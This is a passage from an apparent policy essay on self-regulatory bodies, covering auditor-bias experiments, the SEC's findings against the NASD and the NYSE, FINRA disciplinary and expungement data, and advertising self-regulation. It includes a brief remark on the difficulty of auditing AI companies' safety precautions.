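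In a second study the overall gap was smaller, at 69% against 64% and 62%, and could easily be chance. But when the evidence pointed to a bad firm, which is where a difference would do the most harm, auditors still called the firm good 42% of the time if it had chosen and paid them, and about 20% of the time otherwise.

If this holds outside the laboratory, random assignment may have mattered more in Gujarat than central payment. It would also be slightly reassuring about FINRA, whose members pay its fees but can't switch to a rival SRO. But no version of the experiment let the firm choose an auditor without paying, so choice may do harm only when the firm also pays. The fee was also fixed, whereas FINRA's members help govern the body they pay for.

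Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* studies a reform that stopped local politicians from appointing their municipality's auditors and assigned auditors at random instead. The reform reached municipalities at different times, so those already under the new system could be compared with those still waiting. Municipalities under the new system ran better budget surpluses and repaid more debt, largely because they could raise more tax. This strengthens the case for random assignment, although part of the effect came from changes in which auditors served and where.

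### Whether auditors know that they are biased

The auditors discussed so far could have been lying. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, argue that people who work for a client often come to believe what suits the client. If so, threatening to punish auditors for fraud won't help much, because they don't think they are committing it.

Moore and colleagues first gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five difficult accounting cases. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect is modest, but the manipulation was only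 a few words on a questionnaire, with no fee and no real client. The consent form also had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, which probably put the auditors on their guard.

Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 112 paid volunteers, to test whether people believed their own slanted judgments. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenter a valuation and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of a figure from impartial experts. The experts valued the company at $14 million, while the sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, even though the agents had just read the same information and the bonus rewarded accuracy.

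Two of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected more bias when agents' pay depended more on the client's success, but agents on a fixed fee were not significantly less biased. They also expected more bias when agents got to know their clients, but a third experiment with another 112 people found no significant difference. Merely being on someone's side was apparently enough to bias the agents. In that third experiment, 57% of the agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were.

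The agents may have just wanted to look consistent with the advice they had already given. They were also advocates, which an auditor is not supposed to be. Only experiments with other participants, not the one with professional auditors, tested whether the bias was sincere.

Pensamiento and Valdés found no sign that auditors fooled themselves. Auditors whom a firm had chosen were more likely to say that it was good, especially if they felt obliged to it, but no more likely to believe it. The difference may arise because their auditors saw something close to a numerical probability, whereas a company's value leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking. If so, self-deception would be a bigger danger in audits that depend on judgment.

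### Beyond young volunteers and measurable pollution

Because factories in Gujarat were randomly assigned to the new rules, the two groups were otherwise alike on average, and the more honest reports can be attributed to the rules. No observational study of an SRO can establish causation as confidently. But none of these experiments varied the size or revenue of the violator, so they provide evidence about lax enforcement and almost none about selective enforcement among an SRO's members.

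The laboratory participants were also mostly young, with an average age of about 20 in the social audit experiment and 22 to 24 in the buyer and seller experiments, and they played for small sums. An SRO has lawyers, a budget and years of practice, so it may be better than a volunteer at working out how little it can enforce without suffering for it. Van Koten and Ortmann cite research in which teams played closer to the predictions of game theory than individuals did. However, concern for reputation and fear of prosecution could lead an SRO to enforce more than the participants did, since they weren't risking their careers.

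The Gujarat experiment avoids most of these problems, but it had the unusual advantage that a second person could put a probe in the same chimney. One mismatch between two readings proves little, because emissions vary from day to day, but hundreds of mismatches in the same direction are hard to attribute to chance. A regulator can then tie an auditor's pay to accuracy. AI companies have also promised to hire auditors, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a company's safety precautions are adequate. A second auditor could still examine the same evidence independently, but both auditors might make the same mistake, and if they disagreed, someone would have to decide which was right.

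## Government investigations of stock market self-regulators

The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether an SRO favours its powerful members. The most detailed evidence comes from a 1996 SEC investigation of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the SRO that preceded FINRA. The NASD policed American stockbrokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. The SEC concluded that the NASD had pursued firms that its most influential members disliked, while neglecting to enforce the rules that bound those members.

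### How dealers kept spreads wide

Investors on Nasdaq traded with market makers, firms that offered to buy a stock at one price (the bid) and sell it at a higher one (the ask). An average of eleven market makers competed in each stock, and Nasdaq displayed the highest bid and the lowest ask among them. The gap between those two prices is the inside spread. If the highest bid is $20.50 and the lowest ask is $20.75, an investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250.

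Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition could have narrowed the inside spread to 12.5 cents. But by convention, market makers whose own bids and asks in a stock were at least 75 cents apart quoted that stock only in even eighths (quarters). This kept the inside spread from falling below 25 cents. About 78% of the domestic stocks above $10 in Nasdaq's top tier followed this pattern.

A market maker had little to gain by offering a better price. Firms usually filled their own customers' orders at the best displayed prices, whoever had quoted them, so a better quote attracted few new customers and reduced what every other firm earned.

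The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz drew public attention to the pattern in 1994. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* showed that odd eighths were almost absent from the quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, and raised the question of whether dealers were tacitly colluding. But their only evidence was prices, which cluster on round numbers in many markets without any collusion.

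The SEC could test that innocent explanation because market makers also traded the same stocks on Instinet, a private system whose prices the public didn't see. There they used odd and even eighths about equally, in trades of similar size. Traders also testified that senior colleagues had taught them the convention, and that anyone who broke it could expect complaints by phone. On one tape, a trader who had just narrowed the spread in Cisco shares said it was to get back at a firm that had narrowed Microsoft's, and added, "It's the end of your profits."

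The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the market makers. They could maintain the convention without one because they all profited from it and could punish anyone who broke it.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the convention on 27 June 1990, four years before the economists' study. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had been telling a Nasdaq company that its shares would trade at narrower spreads on the NYSE. Seven of the nine committee members present worked for market-making firms, and NASD lawyers and surveillance staff also attended. According to the SEC's *Appendix* to its report, one member called the convention an "ethic". Two others said that if a firm narrowed a spread, large firms would call to ask why. The committee decided to leave this "internal" matter to a traders' association, and the NASD didn't investigate.

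In 1992 a senior NASD executive reported that the average inside spread had risen from 22.6 to 36.9 cents in a little over three years. He had no hard evidence that dealers were pressuring each other to keep spreads wide, but wrote that "enough people have said it for me to believe it to be true". He wanted the NASD to protect dealers who competed on price. Senior managers asked him for specific instances, and when he had none, they didn't investigate, although finding such instances was the NASD's job.

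After Christie and Schultz's findings reached the press, the NASD publicly denied the problem and sponsored research to discredit them. One of its contracts with an outside economist let it prevent publication by paying $1,000.

This part of the case is clearly lax enforcement. The NASD took no action against any market maker for following the convention, so there was no harsher treatment to compare it with.

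### Strict with small-order traders, lenient with market makers

The evidence of selective enforcement concerns Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically filled small orders at the best displayed prices. Some brokerage firms used it for rapid trading, such as buying at a market maker's old price just after good news. Market makers complained that they lost money to these firms, which they called "SOES bandits". Active use of the system was legal, although the NASD had rules limiting it.

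The NASD made those rules a priority. It set up a telephone line for complaints, kept lists of the firms that used the system heavily and examined them every year. It carried out four coordinated sweeps of these firms between 1991 and 1994, but no sweeps of market makers to look for breaches of the rules on quotes or trade reports. In the first sweep, examiners visited five small-order firms and found no breach of the system's rules. They also reported that some market makers were apparently refusing to honour their own quotes, but nobody followed this up.

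A market maker that refuses to trade at its displayed price breaks the firm quote rule. The NASD looked for such refusals only when someone complained. A complaint could take months to resolve, and even a successful complainant didn't get the trade. In 1993 the NASD received 41 complaints. Early in 1994 it restricted the small-order system, so the active traders moved to another system where market makers could decline their orders. The NASD received more than 4,700 complaints that year.

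The NASD responded by adopting new, unpublished criteria for screening complaints. One criterion ruled out any complaint in which the trader had cancelled the order within three minutes, even though the firm quote rule obliged the market maker to trade as soon as the order arrived. Staff applied the criteria unevenly. They rejected complaints about orders that traders had left open for almost three minutes, but sometimes excused market makers who missed a two-minute limit by a few seconds. In a sample of 1,616 complaints, SEC staff found at least 105 that the NASD should have sent for review or upheld even under its own lenient criteria.

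Market makers also had to report each trade within 90 seconds so investors could see current prices. From February to December 1994, they reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09% on the NYSE. Part of the difference arose because the NYSE ran one reporting system for its whole floor, while each Nasdaq firm ran its own. But the NASD did little to make firms improve. It issued sanctions in 367 trade-reporting cases between July 1990 and June 1994, and only 34 included a fine. Twenty of those fines were $500 or less, although the NASD's guidelines set a minimum of $1,000.

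The SEC also counted formal NASD actions against firms that belonged to the NYSE as well, a group that included the industry's larger firms:

| Year | Refusing to honour quotes | Trade reporting | Excess spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 | 65 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 | 44 |

The SEC opened its formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, and enforcement actions over quotes and trade reports rose sharply the next year. This fits the prediction by DeMarzo and colleagues that a government threat makes a self-regulator enforce more, although the large number of complaints in 1994 may also have contributed to the rise.

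The large numbers for excess spreads are less impressive than they look, because the rule itself may have discouraged competition. It capped each dealer's spread in a stock at 125% of the average of the three narrowest spreads. A dealer who narrowed a spread could therefore force competitors to narrow theirs, which gave competitors another reason to discourage narrowing. The NASD's own surveillance department had warned in a business plan that the rule might lead to collusion.

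The NASD defended its focus on small-order traders by saying that they were a main cause of wide spreads. If that were true, the focus would have been reasonable. But spreads did not narrow when the NASD restricted the small-order system in January 1994. An NASD executive admitted this to market makers in May, yet the NASD later told the SEC that spreads had declined. The SEC took no position on whether particular cases against small-order firms had merit.

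Priorities also can't explain why the staff, applying the same criteria, gave market makers more leeway than complainants. So the NASD's enforcement was selective as well as lax, and it depended more on a firm's type of business and influence than on its size alone.

The NASD also made it harder for small-order firms to join. In New York, a committee drawn largely from market-making firms delayed some applications and made some applicants accept limits on small-order trading that the NASD's rules did not authorise.

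### Why market makers got their way

The SEC blamed the NASD's selective enforcement on market makers' influence over its committees. People from market-making firms held the majority on the committees central to discipline and to running the market. Staff needed a committee's permission to bring a disciplinary case, the same committee could then judge it, and staff couldn't appeal if they lost. The NASD also treated the firms it policed as customers, and its managers asked those firms to rate individual examiners. After a case against a small-order firm, a senior officer congratulated the staff on their service to "our market maker customers and the individual investor".

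The NASD's ownership of Nasdaq made matters worse, even though the NASD wanted narrower spreads. It feared that wide spreads would drive companies to the NYSE, and it made reducing them a corporate goal for 1992. But it chose remedies that market makers would accept, such as replacing the small-order system they hated. An SRO's commercial interests may therefore conflict with each other, and here the interests of the NASD's most powerful members prevailed over those of its own market.

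Lack of staff is a weaker explanation for the NASD's neglect of trade reporting. The NASD said that the complaints of 1994 had diverted staff from trade reporting, but it had neglected the area for years before that, and it had enough staff to conduct repeated inspection sweeps of small-order firms.

The SEC accepted some responsibility too. From 1988 to 1993 it had approved the NASD's successive restrictions on small-order trading, largely deferring to the NASD's expertise. The SEC could read the proposed rules, but the NASD had not adequately told it that factors other than small-order trading were probably keeping spreads wide. In the economic models, a government backstop works only when the government can see what the SRO is doing.

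The NASD settled in August 1996 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC censured it but imposed no fine, and the NASD agreed instead to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The SEC (1996) also required the NASD to give the public more seats on its boards, shield its staff from members' commercial interests and hire professional hearing officers. Other terms required a detailed record of every order and a centre to handle complaints about quotes immediately. The industry committees lost their power to block cases. The NASD had already moved Nasdaq and its regulatory work into separate subsidiaries, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman.

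### Floor brokers and specialists at the New York Stock Exchange

The NYSE failed to police its own members too. Independent floor brokers carried out other people's orders on the trading floor, where they could see prices move before the public could. The law therefore barred them, with some exceptions, from trading there for accounts in which they had an interest. Some evaded the ban by trading in an account under someone else's name and taking a share of the profits, which was 70–90% in the best-known scheme. In 1999, prosecutors said they had probable cause to believe that 64 of the about 500 independent floor brokers had shared profits this way.

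The NYSE had known since at least 1991 that sharing profits might break the law, and in January 1992 one of its committees warned that a profit share could make a broker a "partner" in a trade. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) reports that the exchange checked whether brokers had billed commissions but not how they had calculated them. It also suspended its random checks on floor brokers several times, once for more than two years, so that staff could follow up on tips instead. The exchange learned of the best-known scheme from federal prosecutors.

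This was lax enforcement. The NYSE had too few staff for the work, but the SEC found that its system was inadequate even given the resources the exchange could reasonably have used. Nothing in the SEC's findings indicates that the NYSE favoured some floor brokers over others.

The SEC ordered the NYSE to improve its supervision of everyone on the trading floor, including specialists. Each specialist managed trading in particular stocks and had to match customers' buy and sell orders whenever possible. Between 1999 and 2003, specialists at all seven firms in the business instead traded with customers for their firms' profit. For example, a specialist could buy from one customer and sell to another at a slightly higher price, when the two could have traded with each other. This and similar practices cost customers more than $158 million.

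The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) describes the leniency at every stage of enforcement. The exchange's software ignored orders that had been visible for less than 60 to 90 seconds. For nearly a year and a half after stocks began trading in one-cent steps, it also kept ignoring cases where the spread was under 6.25 cents. It still generated close to 4,000 alerts from 1999 through 2002. Analysts generally reviewed the alerts for only one random day a month at each firm. Managers and analysts thought that about three-quarters of the alerts they reviewed were probably violations, but they referred only about 200 for investigation, and investigators sent none of those to the Enforcement Division.

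During those four years, the NYSE issued six warning letters and 24 fines for these practices. The fines totalled about $17,500, or roughly $1 for every $9,000 of harm to customers. The NYSE fined one firm for 28 violations in 1996, warned it for 24 more in 1998, and fined it $1,000 for another 30 in 1999. Firms always said the trades were accidental, and investigators accepted this without interviewing the specialists, even though trading ahead of a customer took several more keystrokes than matching the two orders.

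Some doubt remains about the specialists' intent. In 2009 an SEC judge found that a group of them had broken NYSE rules but cleared them of fraud. That ruling makes the NYSE's reluctance to allege deliberate wrongdoing easier to understand, but repeated violations could have justified tougher discipline regardless of intent.

The specialist case shows extreme laxity but not selective enforcement, because all seven firms benefited and the SEC did not compare them with less important members who had committed equally serious violations.

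### Missed warnings at Nasdaq and FINRA

In 2002 a brokerage called MarketXT made large numbers of wash trades, in which a trader is in effect on both sides, to collect rebates that Nasdaq paid for trading activity. The SEC (2005) reported that Nasdaq employees noticed the suspicious trading but did not alert the NASD's regulatory subsidiary, whose own software missed it. This was mainly a failure of coordination, and so of capacity. Separating Nasdaq from its regulator was meant to protect enforcement from commercial pressure, but it had also left the regulator dependent on another organisation for information.

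A special committee of FINRA's board examined a different kind of failure in 2009, after the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford came to light. FINRA supervised both men's brokerage firms, but Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, and the main obstacle was that FINRA had no authority over that business. The committee still concluded that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued.

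Stanford's brokerage sold certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had received several credible warnings about them, but its staff doubted that the certificates counted as securities under US law. Jurisdiction was a weaker excuse in this case, because the NASD supervised the brokerage that sold them. The handling of Stanford looks more like lax investigation, made worse by legal uncertainty, than favouritism. Neither fraud allows a comparison of favoured and unfavoured members, so neither is good evidence of selective enforcement.

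### What the files reveal and what they miss

Disciplinary statistics alone would not have revealed most of this. The NASD brought no cases over the pricing convention in 1990, but it would also have brought none if the convention had not existed. Thirty minor sanctions in four years could have meant that NYSE specialists were unusually honest, and only the alerts that analysts had set aside showed otherwise.

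The SEC could compel the NASD and its members to hand over material they would never have published. Its staff listened to thousands of hours of traders' phone calls, read hundreds of thousands of pages and questioned dozens of witnesses under oath. This evidence showed when the NASD learned of the convention, which complaints it rejected and why. The tapes also recorded NASD staff bending the rules for market makers. When a trader asked to escape a suspension, a clerk agreed but said "we're not supposed to be doing this". A surveillance supervisor told another trader to change the time on a trade report so that the trade would appear to predate a trading halt.

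These reports have weaknesses as evidence. The NASD and the NYSE settled, so no court tested the findings against a full defence. The SEC had also approved the small-order rules itself, which gave it some reason to emphasise the NASD's failings.

A more serious problem is that the SEC investigates SROs after something has gone wrong. The NASD inquiry followed the economists' study, press reports and complaints from small-order firms that the NASD was targeting them. The SEC has no reason to write at length about an SRO that enforces its rules well. In 1996 it could list only four recent enforcement actions against SROs, going back to 1980. These cases aren't a fair sample, and we can't use them to calculate how often SROs fail.

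The bias doesn't necessarily make SROs look worse than they are, because some failures never come to light. The floor brokers' schemes lasted about five years, and the NASD's 1990 discussion would probably have stayed private without the SEC's investigation. The cases do show that an SRO can know about widespread misconduct for years and do very little, even when a federal agency supervises it.

### Whether the reforms worked

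The clearest test of a reform is the NYSE's record after 1999, which was poor. The exchange had promised to monitor its floor continuously and investigate possible violations thoroughly, but the specialists' misconduct continued until 2003. The instructions it wrote for its analysts after the 1999 order even put less emphasis on one of the worst practices than the previous version had.

The 2005 settlement went further by requiring an outside auditor to examine the NYSE's enforcement every two years through 2011, for which the NYSE set aside $20 million. The SEC also required the exchange's chief regulatory officer to certify compliance every year for five years. These requirements are close to Van Koten's proposal that a public authority check whether an SRO does what it has announced. The NYSE had also removed its members from its board and moved its trading investigators into the Enforcement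 Division. According to Investment Executive's *Former NYSE specialist members charged with securities fraud*, the NYSE's head of regulation, Richard Ketchum, said in 2005 that the new structure was working. However, it was only about a year old, and he was in charge of it.

The SEC also began to hold individuals responsible. In May 2005 it sued the chief executive of the National Stock Exchange, David Colker, over the exchange's failure to enforce a trading rule on its dealers from 1997 through 2003. Colker settled without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2005).

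The public gained a lasting role in governing the NASD, which had sold much of its interest in stock markets by 2005. FINRA inherited the stronger public role. MarketXT, Madoff and Stanford all escaped detection after the 1996 settlement, but those failures had different causes from the favouritism that the settlement addressed, so they are little evidence of whether market makers lost their privileges. Testing that would require comparing how the NASD treated similar violations by market makers and other firms before and after 1996, and the SEC's published cases don't provide that comparison.

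There is better evidence that investors' costs fell. Market makers began to abandon the pricing convention in May 1994, amid bad publicity and then lawsuits, two years before the NASD settled. In 1997 the SEC began requiring market makers to display customers' orders that improved on their own quotes, and to publish the better prices they had been offering on private systems such as Instinet. *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (Barclay, Christie and colleagues, 1999) found that spreads then fell sharply. The new rules let the public compete directly with market makers, so the improvement depended much less on how willing the NASD was to discipline them.

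## Statistical studies of brokers' disciplinary records

The SEC investigated a few self-regulators that were already in trouble, whereas disciplinary records cover almost every American stockbroker. Researchers can therefore use the records to calculate how common misconduct is and to find out what happens to the people responsible. But most of this research concerns individual brokers, which makes favouritism towards large firms harder to detect.

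### What BrokerCheck includes and omits

FINRA runs a free website, BrokerCheck, where anyone can look up a broker's licences, past employers and disciplinary history. The history includes criminal cases, regulators' sanctions, lawsuits, arbitration awards and customer complaints. Small complaints don't always appear. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) explains that a written complaint is included if the customer claims more than $5,000, but an oral one only if it leads to a settlement above $15,000.

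Many of these entries come from customers, employers and courts, so a broker whom FINRA has never punished can still have a long record. This makes BrokerCheck more useful than a list of FINRA's own sanctions, which would be empty if FINRA did nothing. But many of the allegations are unverified, and a complaint can name the wrong broker.

BrokerCheck also omits any misconduct that customers never noticed. FINRA publishes only part of its registration database, and people who work solely as investment advisers don't appear because the SEC is their main regulator. Brokers can have customer complaints erased.

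### How often brokers reoffend

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used BrokerCheck to study US financial advisers. They had records for about 1.2 million people from 2005 to 2015, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. They counted only the more serious entries as misconduct, such as settled customer disputes, regulators' sanctions and dismissals after an allegation.

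About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. In the 2016 version of the study, Egan and colleagues reported that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. That left about 28 of every 100 advisers with new misconduct out of the industry for more than a year.

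Employers, not FINRA, imposed these penalties. Some firms were evidently much more tolerant of misconduct than others, since those with persistent misconduct survived alongside those with clean records. One possible reason firms with persistent misconduct survived is that many small investors don't know BrokerCheck exists and so never take their business elsewhere.

Honigsberg and Jacob's figures weaken the case that FINRA should have barred far more people. They imply that about 94% of brokers with misconduct on their records got no new misconduct entry in a given year, so barring all of them would have ended many careers to prevent a much smaller number of offences. Still, the high rate of reoffending shows that FINRA had good information about where to look.

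### Brokers who have their records erased

A broker can ask arbitrators to erase, or "expunge", a customer complaint. FINRA's rules allow this only if the complaint was false, clearly mistaken or factually impossible, or if the broker wasn't involved. Honigsberg and Jacob searched FINRA's published arbitration awards and found 6,660 requests from 2007 to 2016, equivalent to about 12% of the allegations made by customers and firms. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

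Some of those complaints were probably valid. Honigsberg and Jacob could find the settlement amount in only about a quarter of cases, but where customers received money, the average was above $200,000 in every year. Firms sometimes settle weak claims to save on legal costs, but probably rarely for that much.

Honigsberg and Jacob then combined the requests with BrokerCheck records for 1.23 million brokers. In an average year, 0.70% of brokers had new misconduct, counting misconduct that arbitrators later erased. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for brokers who had won an erasure and had no other misconduct on record. Honigsberg and Jacob describe these brokers as 3.3 times as likely to offend as the average broker, but adding 2.3 points to 0.70% gives 3.0%, or about 4.3 times the average. By either figure, investors could have used the erased complaints to help judge which brokers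 were more likely to offend.

This doesn't show that erasing a complaint makes a broker behave worse. To test that, Honigsberg and Jacob used the random selection of arbitrators. FINRA's computer draws a random list of potential arbitrators for each case, and the two sides then strike out the names they like least. Among arbitrators with five or more cases, some had granted every request to erase a complaint and others had refused every one, so a broker with a borderline case had a better chance with a lenient list. Brokers with lenient and strict lists should otherwise be much alike, so a later difference in their conduct probably comes from the erasures.

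When Honigsberg and Jacob measured a list's leniency by its median arbitrator in this test, winning an erasure led to 0.31 more years with new allegations over the follow-up period. When they used the average instead, the effect was only about 0.04 years and could easily have been chance. They found more consistent evidence that brokers who won one erasure went on to win others. Winners may have taken more risks because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more severely and an erased offence no longer counts. They may also have learned that asking for an erasure works.

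FINRA tightened the expungement process in October 2023. A broker who files a request separately from the customer's case now faces three randomly chosen arbitrators, who must agree unanimously. Neither side can strike an arbitrator, so, as in the Gujarat audit experiment, the party under scrutiny no longer helps choose who judges it. FINRA also set time limits on requests and arranged for state regulators to be notified of them.

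Arbitrators had granted about 90% of these separate requests between January 2019 and August 2023, according to a report covered by Mondovisione (2023), and brokerage firms had left 92% of them unopposed. In 2025, arbitrators granted 174 of 254, or 69%, according to FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*. The new panels are probably stricter, but the time limits also changed which requests reached them, so the fall in approvals doesn't show the effect of random selection alone.

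### FINRA's sanctions in 2025

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025. The table shows its other main sanctions. The figures for 2025 come from FINRA's annual report and those for earlier years from its *Key Statistics*, and FINRA may not count every case the same way in both.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
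| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Restitution ordered ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

Suspensions of individuals fell by about a third in 2025, but without knowing how often brokers broke the rules, nobody can tell whether FINRA became more lenient or brokers behaved better. FINRA also referred 1,729 cases of possible fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement, so some of the resulting penalties will appear in those agencies' statistics instead of FINRA's.

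Even basic totals differ between sources. For 2024, FINRA reports 730 new disciplinary actions, while the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 552. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the law firm put fines, restitution and disgorgement (the surrender of illegal profits) at $154 million for 2025, up 77% from the year before. FINRA's figures for those three items add up to about $95 million.

BrokerCheck records can roughly substitute for a violation rate. FINRA barred or suspended 422 people in 2025, or about one in 1,500 of the 630,000 it oversees. In Honigsberg and Jacob's data, about one broker in 140 had new misconduct in an average year. So FINRA may bar or suspend roughly a tenth as many brokers as have serious misconduct newly recorded. The comparison is loose because the data come from different years and the misconduct figures include settled complaints, which may not involve a violation.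 It also leaves out unreported violations.

### Whether FINRA treats large firms more leniently

Small brokerages complain that FINRA singles them out, and the statistics can support or undermine that complaint depending on whether disciplinary actions are counted per firm or per broker. InvestmentNews' *FINRA snapshot shows concentration in largest firms, coastal states* reports that 149 large firms employ about 82% of brokers, more than 530,000 people. Small firms make up 89% of FINRA's members but employ about 9% of brokers.

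Relative to the number of brokers they employ, small firms faced formal actions from FINRA more often than large firms did in 2025. CSG Law counted 103 formal actions against small firms, or about 1.8 for every thousand of their brokers. At that rate, large firms would have faced more than 900, but FINRA brought only 431 actions of any kind against anyone.

On a per-firm basis, six actions against the 149 large firms would be enough to give them a higher rate than the small firms' three or four per hundred. Neither denominator is obviously right. A large firm has more people who could break a rule, but a single action against it may cover a failure that affected thousands of brokers.

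Egan and colleagues found that more than 15% of advisers at some of the largest firms had misconduct records, over twice the national share. Part of that difference may arise because large firms can afford to settle with unhappy customers, and a settlement creates a record. If a tiny firm has no money, its customers may get nothing, and their complaints are less likely to appear in the records.

Erasures may distort the comparison in the other direction. Brokers who won them worked at firms with a median of 10,342 brokers, compared with 1,682 for those who lost. Favouritism, better lawyers or weaker complaints could explain the difference. Arbitrators made the decisions rather than FINRA's staff, but FINRA designed the system. The erasures make large firms' records look cleaner than they otherwise would.

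No study of FINRA seems to compare large and small firms with similar violations and similar evidence against them. FINRA's treatment of some important groups has also had little academic study. Tuch (2015), in *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, noted that scholars had paid little attention to how investment bankers, whom FINRA also polices, regulate themselves.

FINRA recently had a good opportunity to fill this gap when it hired a law professor and a former SEC commissioner to review its enforcement. They met dozens of times with staff, member firms, investor advocates and others. In their report, *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, Eckert and Paredes (2026) call the usual statistics an imperfect indication of success. But FINRA didn't ask them to analyse its cases, and they describe their recommendations as a product of personal judgment rather than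 data analysis or an audit. Examinations and surveillance were also outside their remit, so they would not have discovered whether FINRA scrutinises its largest members less closely.

### Whether a government agency would be fairer

Even if someone showed that FINRA favours large firms, it wouldn't follow that a government agency should replace it, because the agency might favour them too.

In *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers*, Gadinis (2012) examined the SEC's cases against investment banks and brokerages from before the financial crisis, up to April 2007. He found that defendants from big firms fared better than those from small ones. An earlier version of the study, *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (Gadinis, 2009), reported that the SEC was more likely to bring big-firm defendants before its own administrative judges than to take them to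 court, even after controlling for the type of violation and the harm to investors. Gadinis treats administrative proceedings as more favourable to defendants. Actions against big firms were also more likely to penalise only the company, not individuals, according to an abstract reprinted in Crossing Wall Street's *From the Department of No Surprise*.

These controls make Gadinis's evidence much better than raw counts of FINRA's cases, but they don't rule out every innocent explanation. Two cases can involve the same kind of violation and the same losses, yet differ in how deliberate the misconduct was or how easily the SEC could prove it. For example, the owner of a ten-person brokerage may have committed the fraud personally, while responsibility at a large bank may be spread so widely that the SEC can't build a case against any individual. In the notation used earlier, Gadinis held much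 of the seriousness *s* constant but could not fully control for the evidence *e*.

Still, brokerages don't elect the SEC's commissioners or sit on its board, so if the SEC did favour big firms, member control can't have been the reason. Moving enforcement from an SRO to an agency would stop members' votes and fees from biasing it, but large firms would still have better lawyers and be better able to prolong a case.

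The right question is therefore whether FINRA is more selective than the SEC would be in its place. Nobody can answer that yet, because there is no study of FINRA comparable to Gadinis's study of the SEC. His data are also nearly twenty years old, and the SEC may have changed since then.

### Exchanges owned by shareholders

Another option is to keep enforcement private but change who owns the enforcer. Traders once owned many of the stock and futures exchanges that policed them. From the 1990s, most of the world's major exchanges became companies with outside shareholders, and regulators such as the SEC worried that the exchanges would cut enforcement to increase profits.

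Reiffen and Robe (2008), in *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, argue that an exchange owned by outside shareholders often has more reason to investigate brokers than one owned by the brokers themselves. Extending a 2005 model by DeMarzo and colleagues, they reason that brokers who own an exchange prefer few investigations because customers then pay them more to stay honest, while outside shareholders have no reason to protect that extra pay.

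Suppose that more investigations would cost an exchange $2 per trade and let customers pay their brokers $10 less to keep them honest. An exchange run for its brokers would refuse, because the brokers would lose $10. An exchange run for shareholders could investigate more and raise its own charges by up to $10 without making customers worse off. If it raised them by the full $10, its shareholders would gain $8 per trade, which gives it a profit motive to be stricter.

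An exchange that cut enforcement might lose business, since investors who expect brokers to cheat them can trade elsewhere. Reiffen and Robe also considered brokers who differ from one another, and found that an exchange owned by its members is more likely to tolerate some cheating.

In the example, brokers and shareholders together end up $2 worse off. Reiffen and Robe acknowledge that if stricter enforcement lowers total profit, exchanges must have had other reasons for selling shares to outsiders. They also limit their argument to rules about how brokers treat their customers' orders. It doesn't cover insider trading, price manipulation or the standards for listing a company, where an exchange might profit from leniency in ways the model leaves out.

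The model fits the NASD case in one respect, since the NASD wanted narrower spreads for the sake of its market but gave way to the market makers on its committees. Data on enforcement would be a better test, but the studies of converted exchanges that Reiffen and Robe cite measured things like trading volume, trading costs and financial performance, not how often the exchanges punished brokers for cheating.

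## Rulings and independent checks in advertising self-regulation

Outsiders rarely see what a broker does with a customer's money, but anyone can judge an advertisement against the industry's code. Researchers can therefore estimate how often advertisements break it, whereas the research on FINRA has no such estimate. But the result depends on how they read the code, and rules such as those on appeal to children leave plenty of room for disagreement.

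### How the American and British bodies work

The American advertising industry created the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation. BBB National Programs, a non-profit, now runs it, largely on money from companies, including the fees they pay to bring cases. NAD decides whether claims in national advertisements are truthful and accurate. Most cases come from competitors, according to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), but consumers and advocacy groups can also file them, and NAD can open its own. NAD can't fine anyone, but it can recommend that the advertiser change or drop a claim. Appeals go to the National Advertising Review Board.

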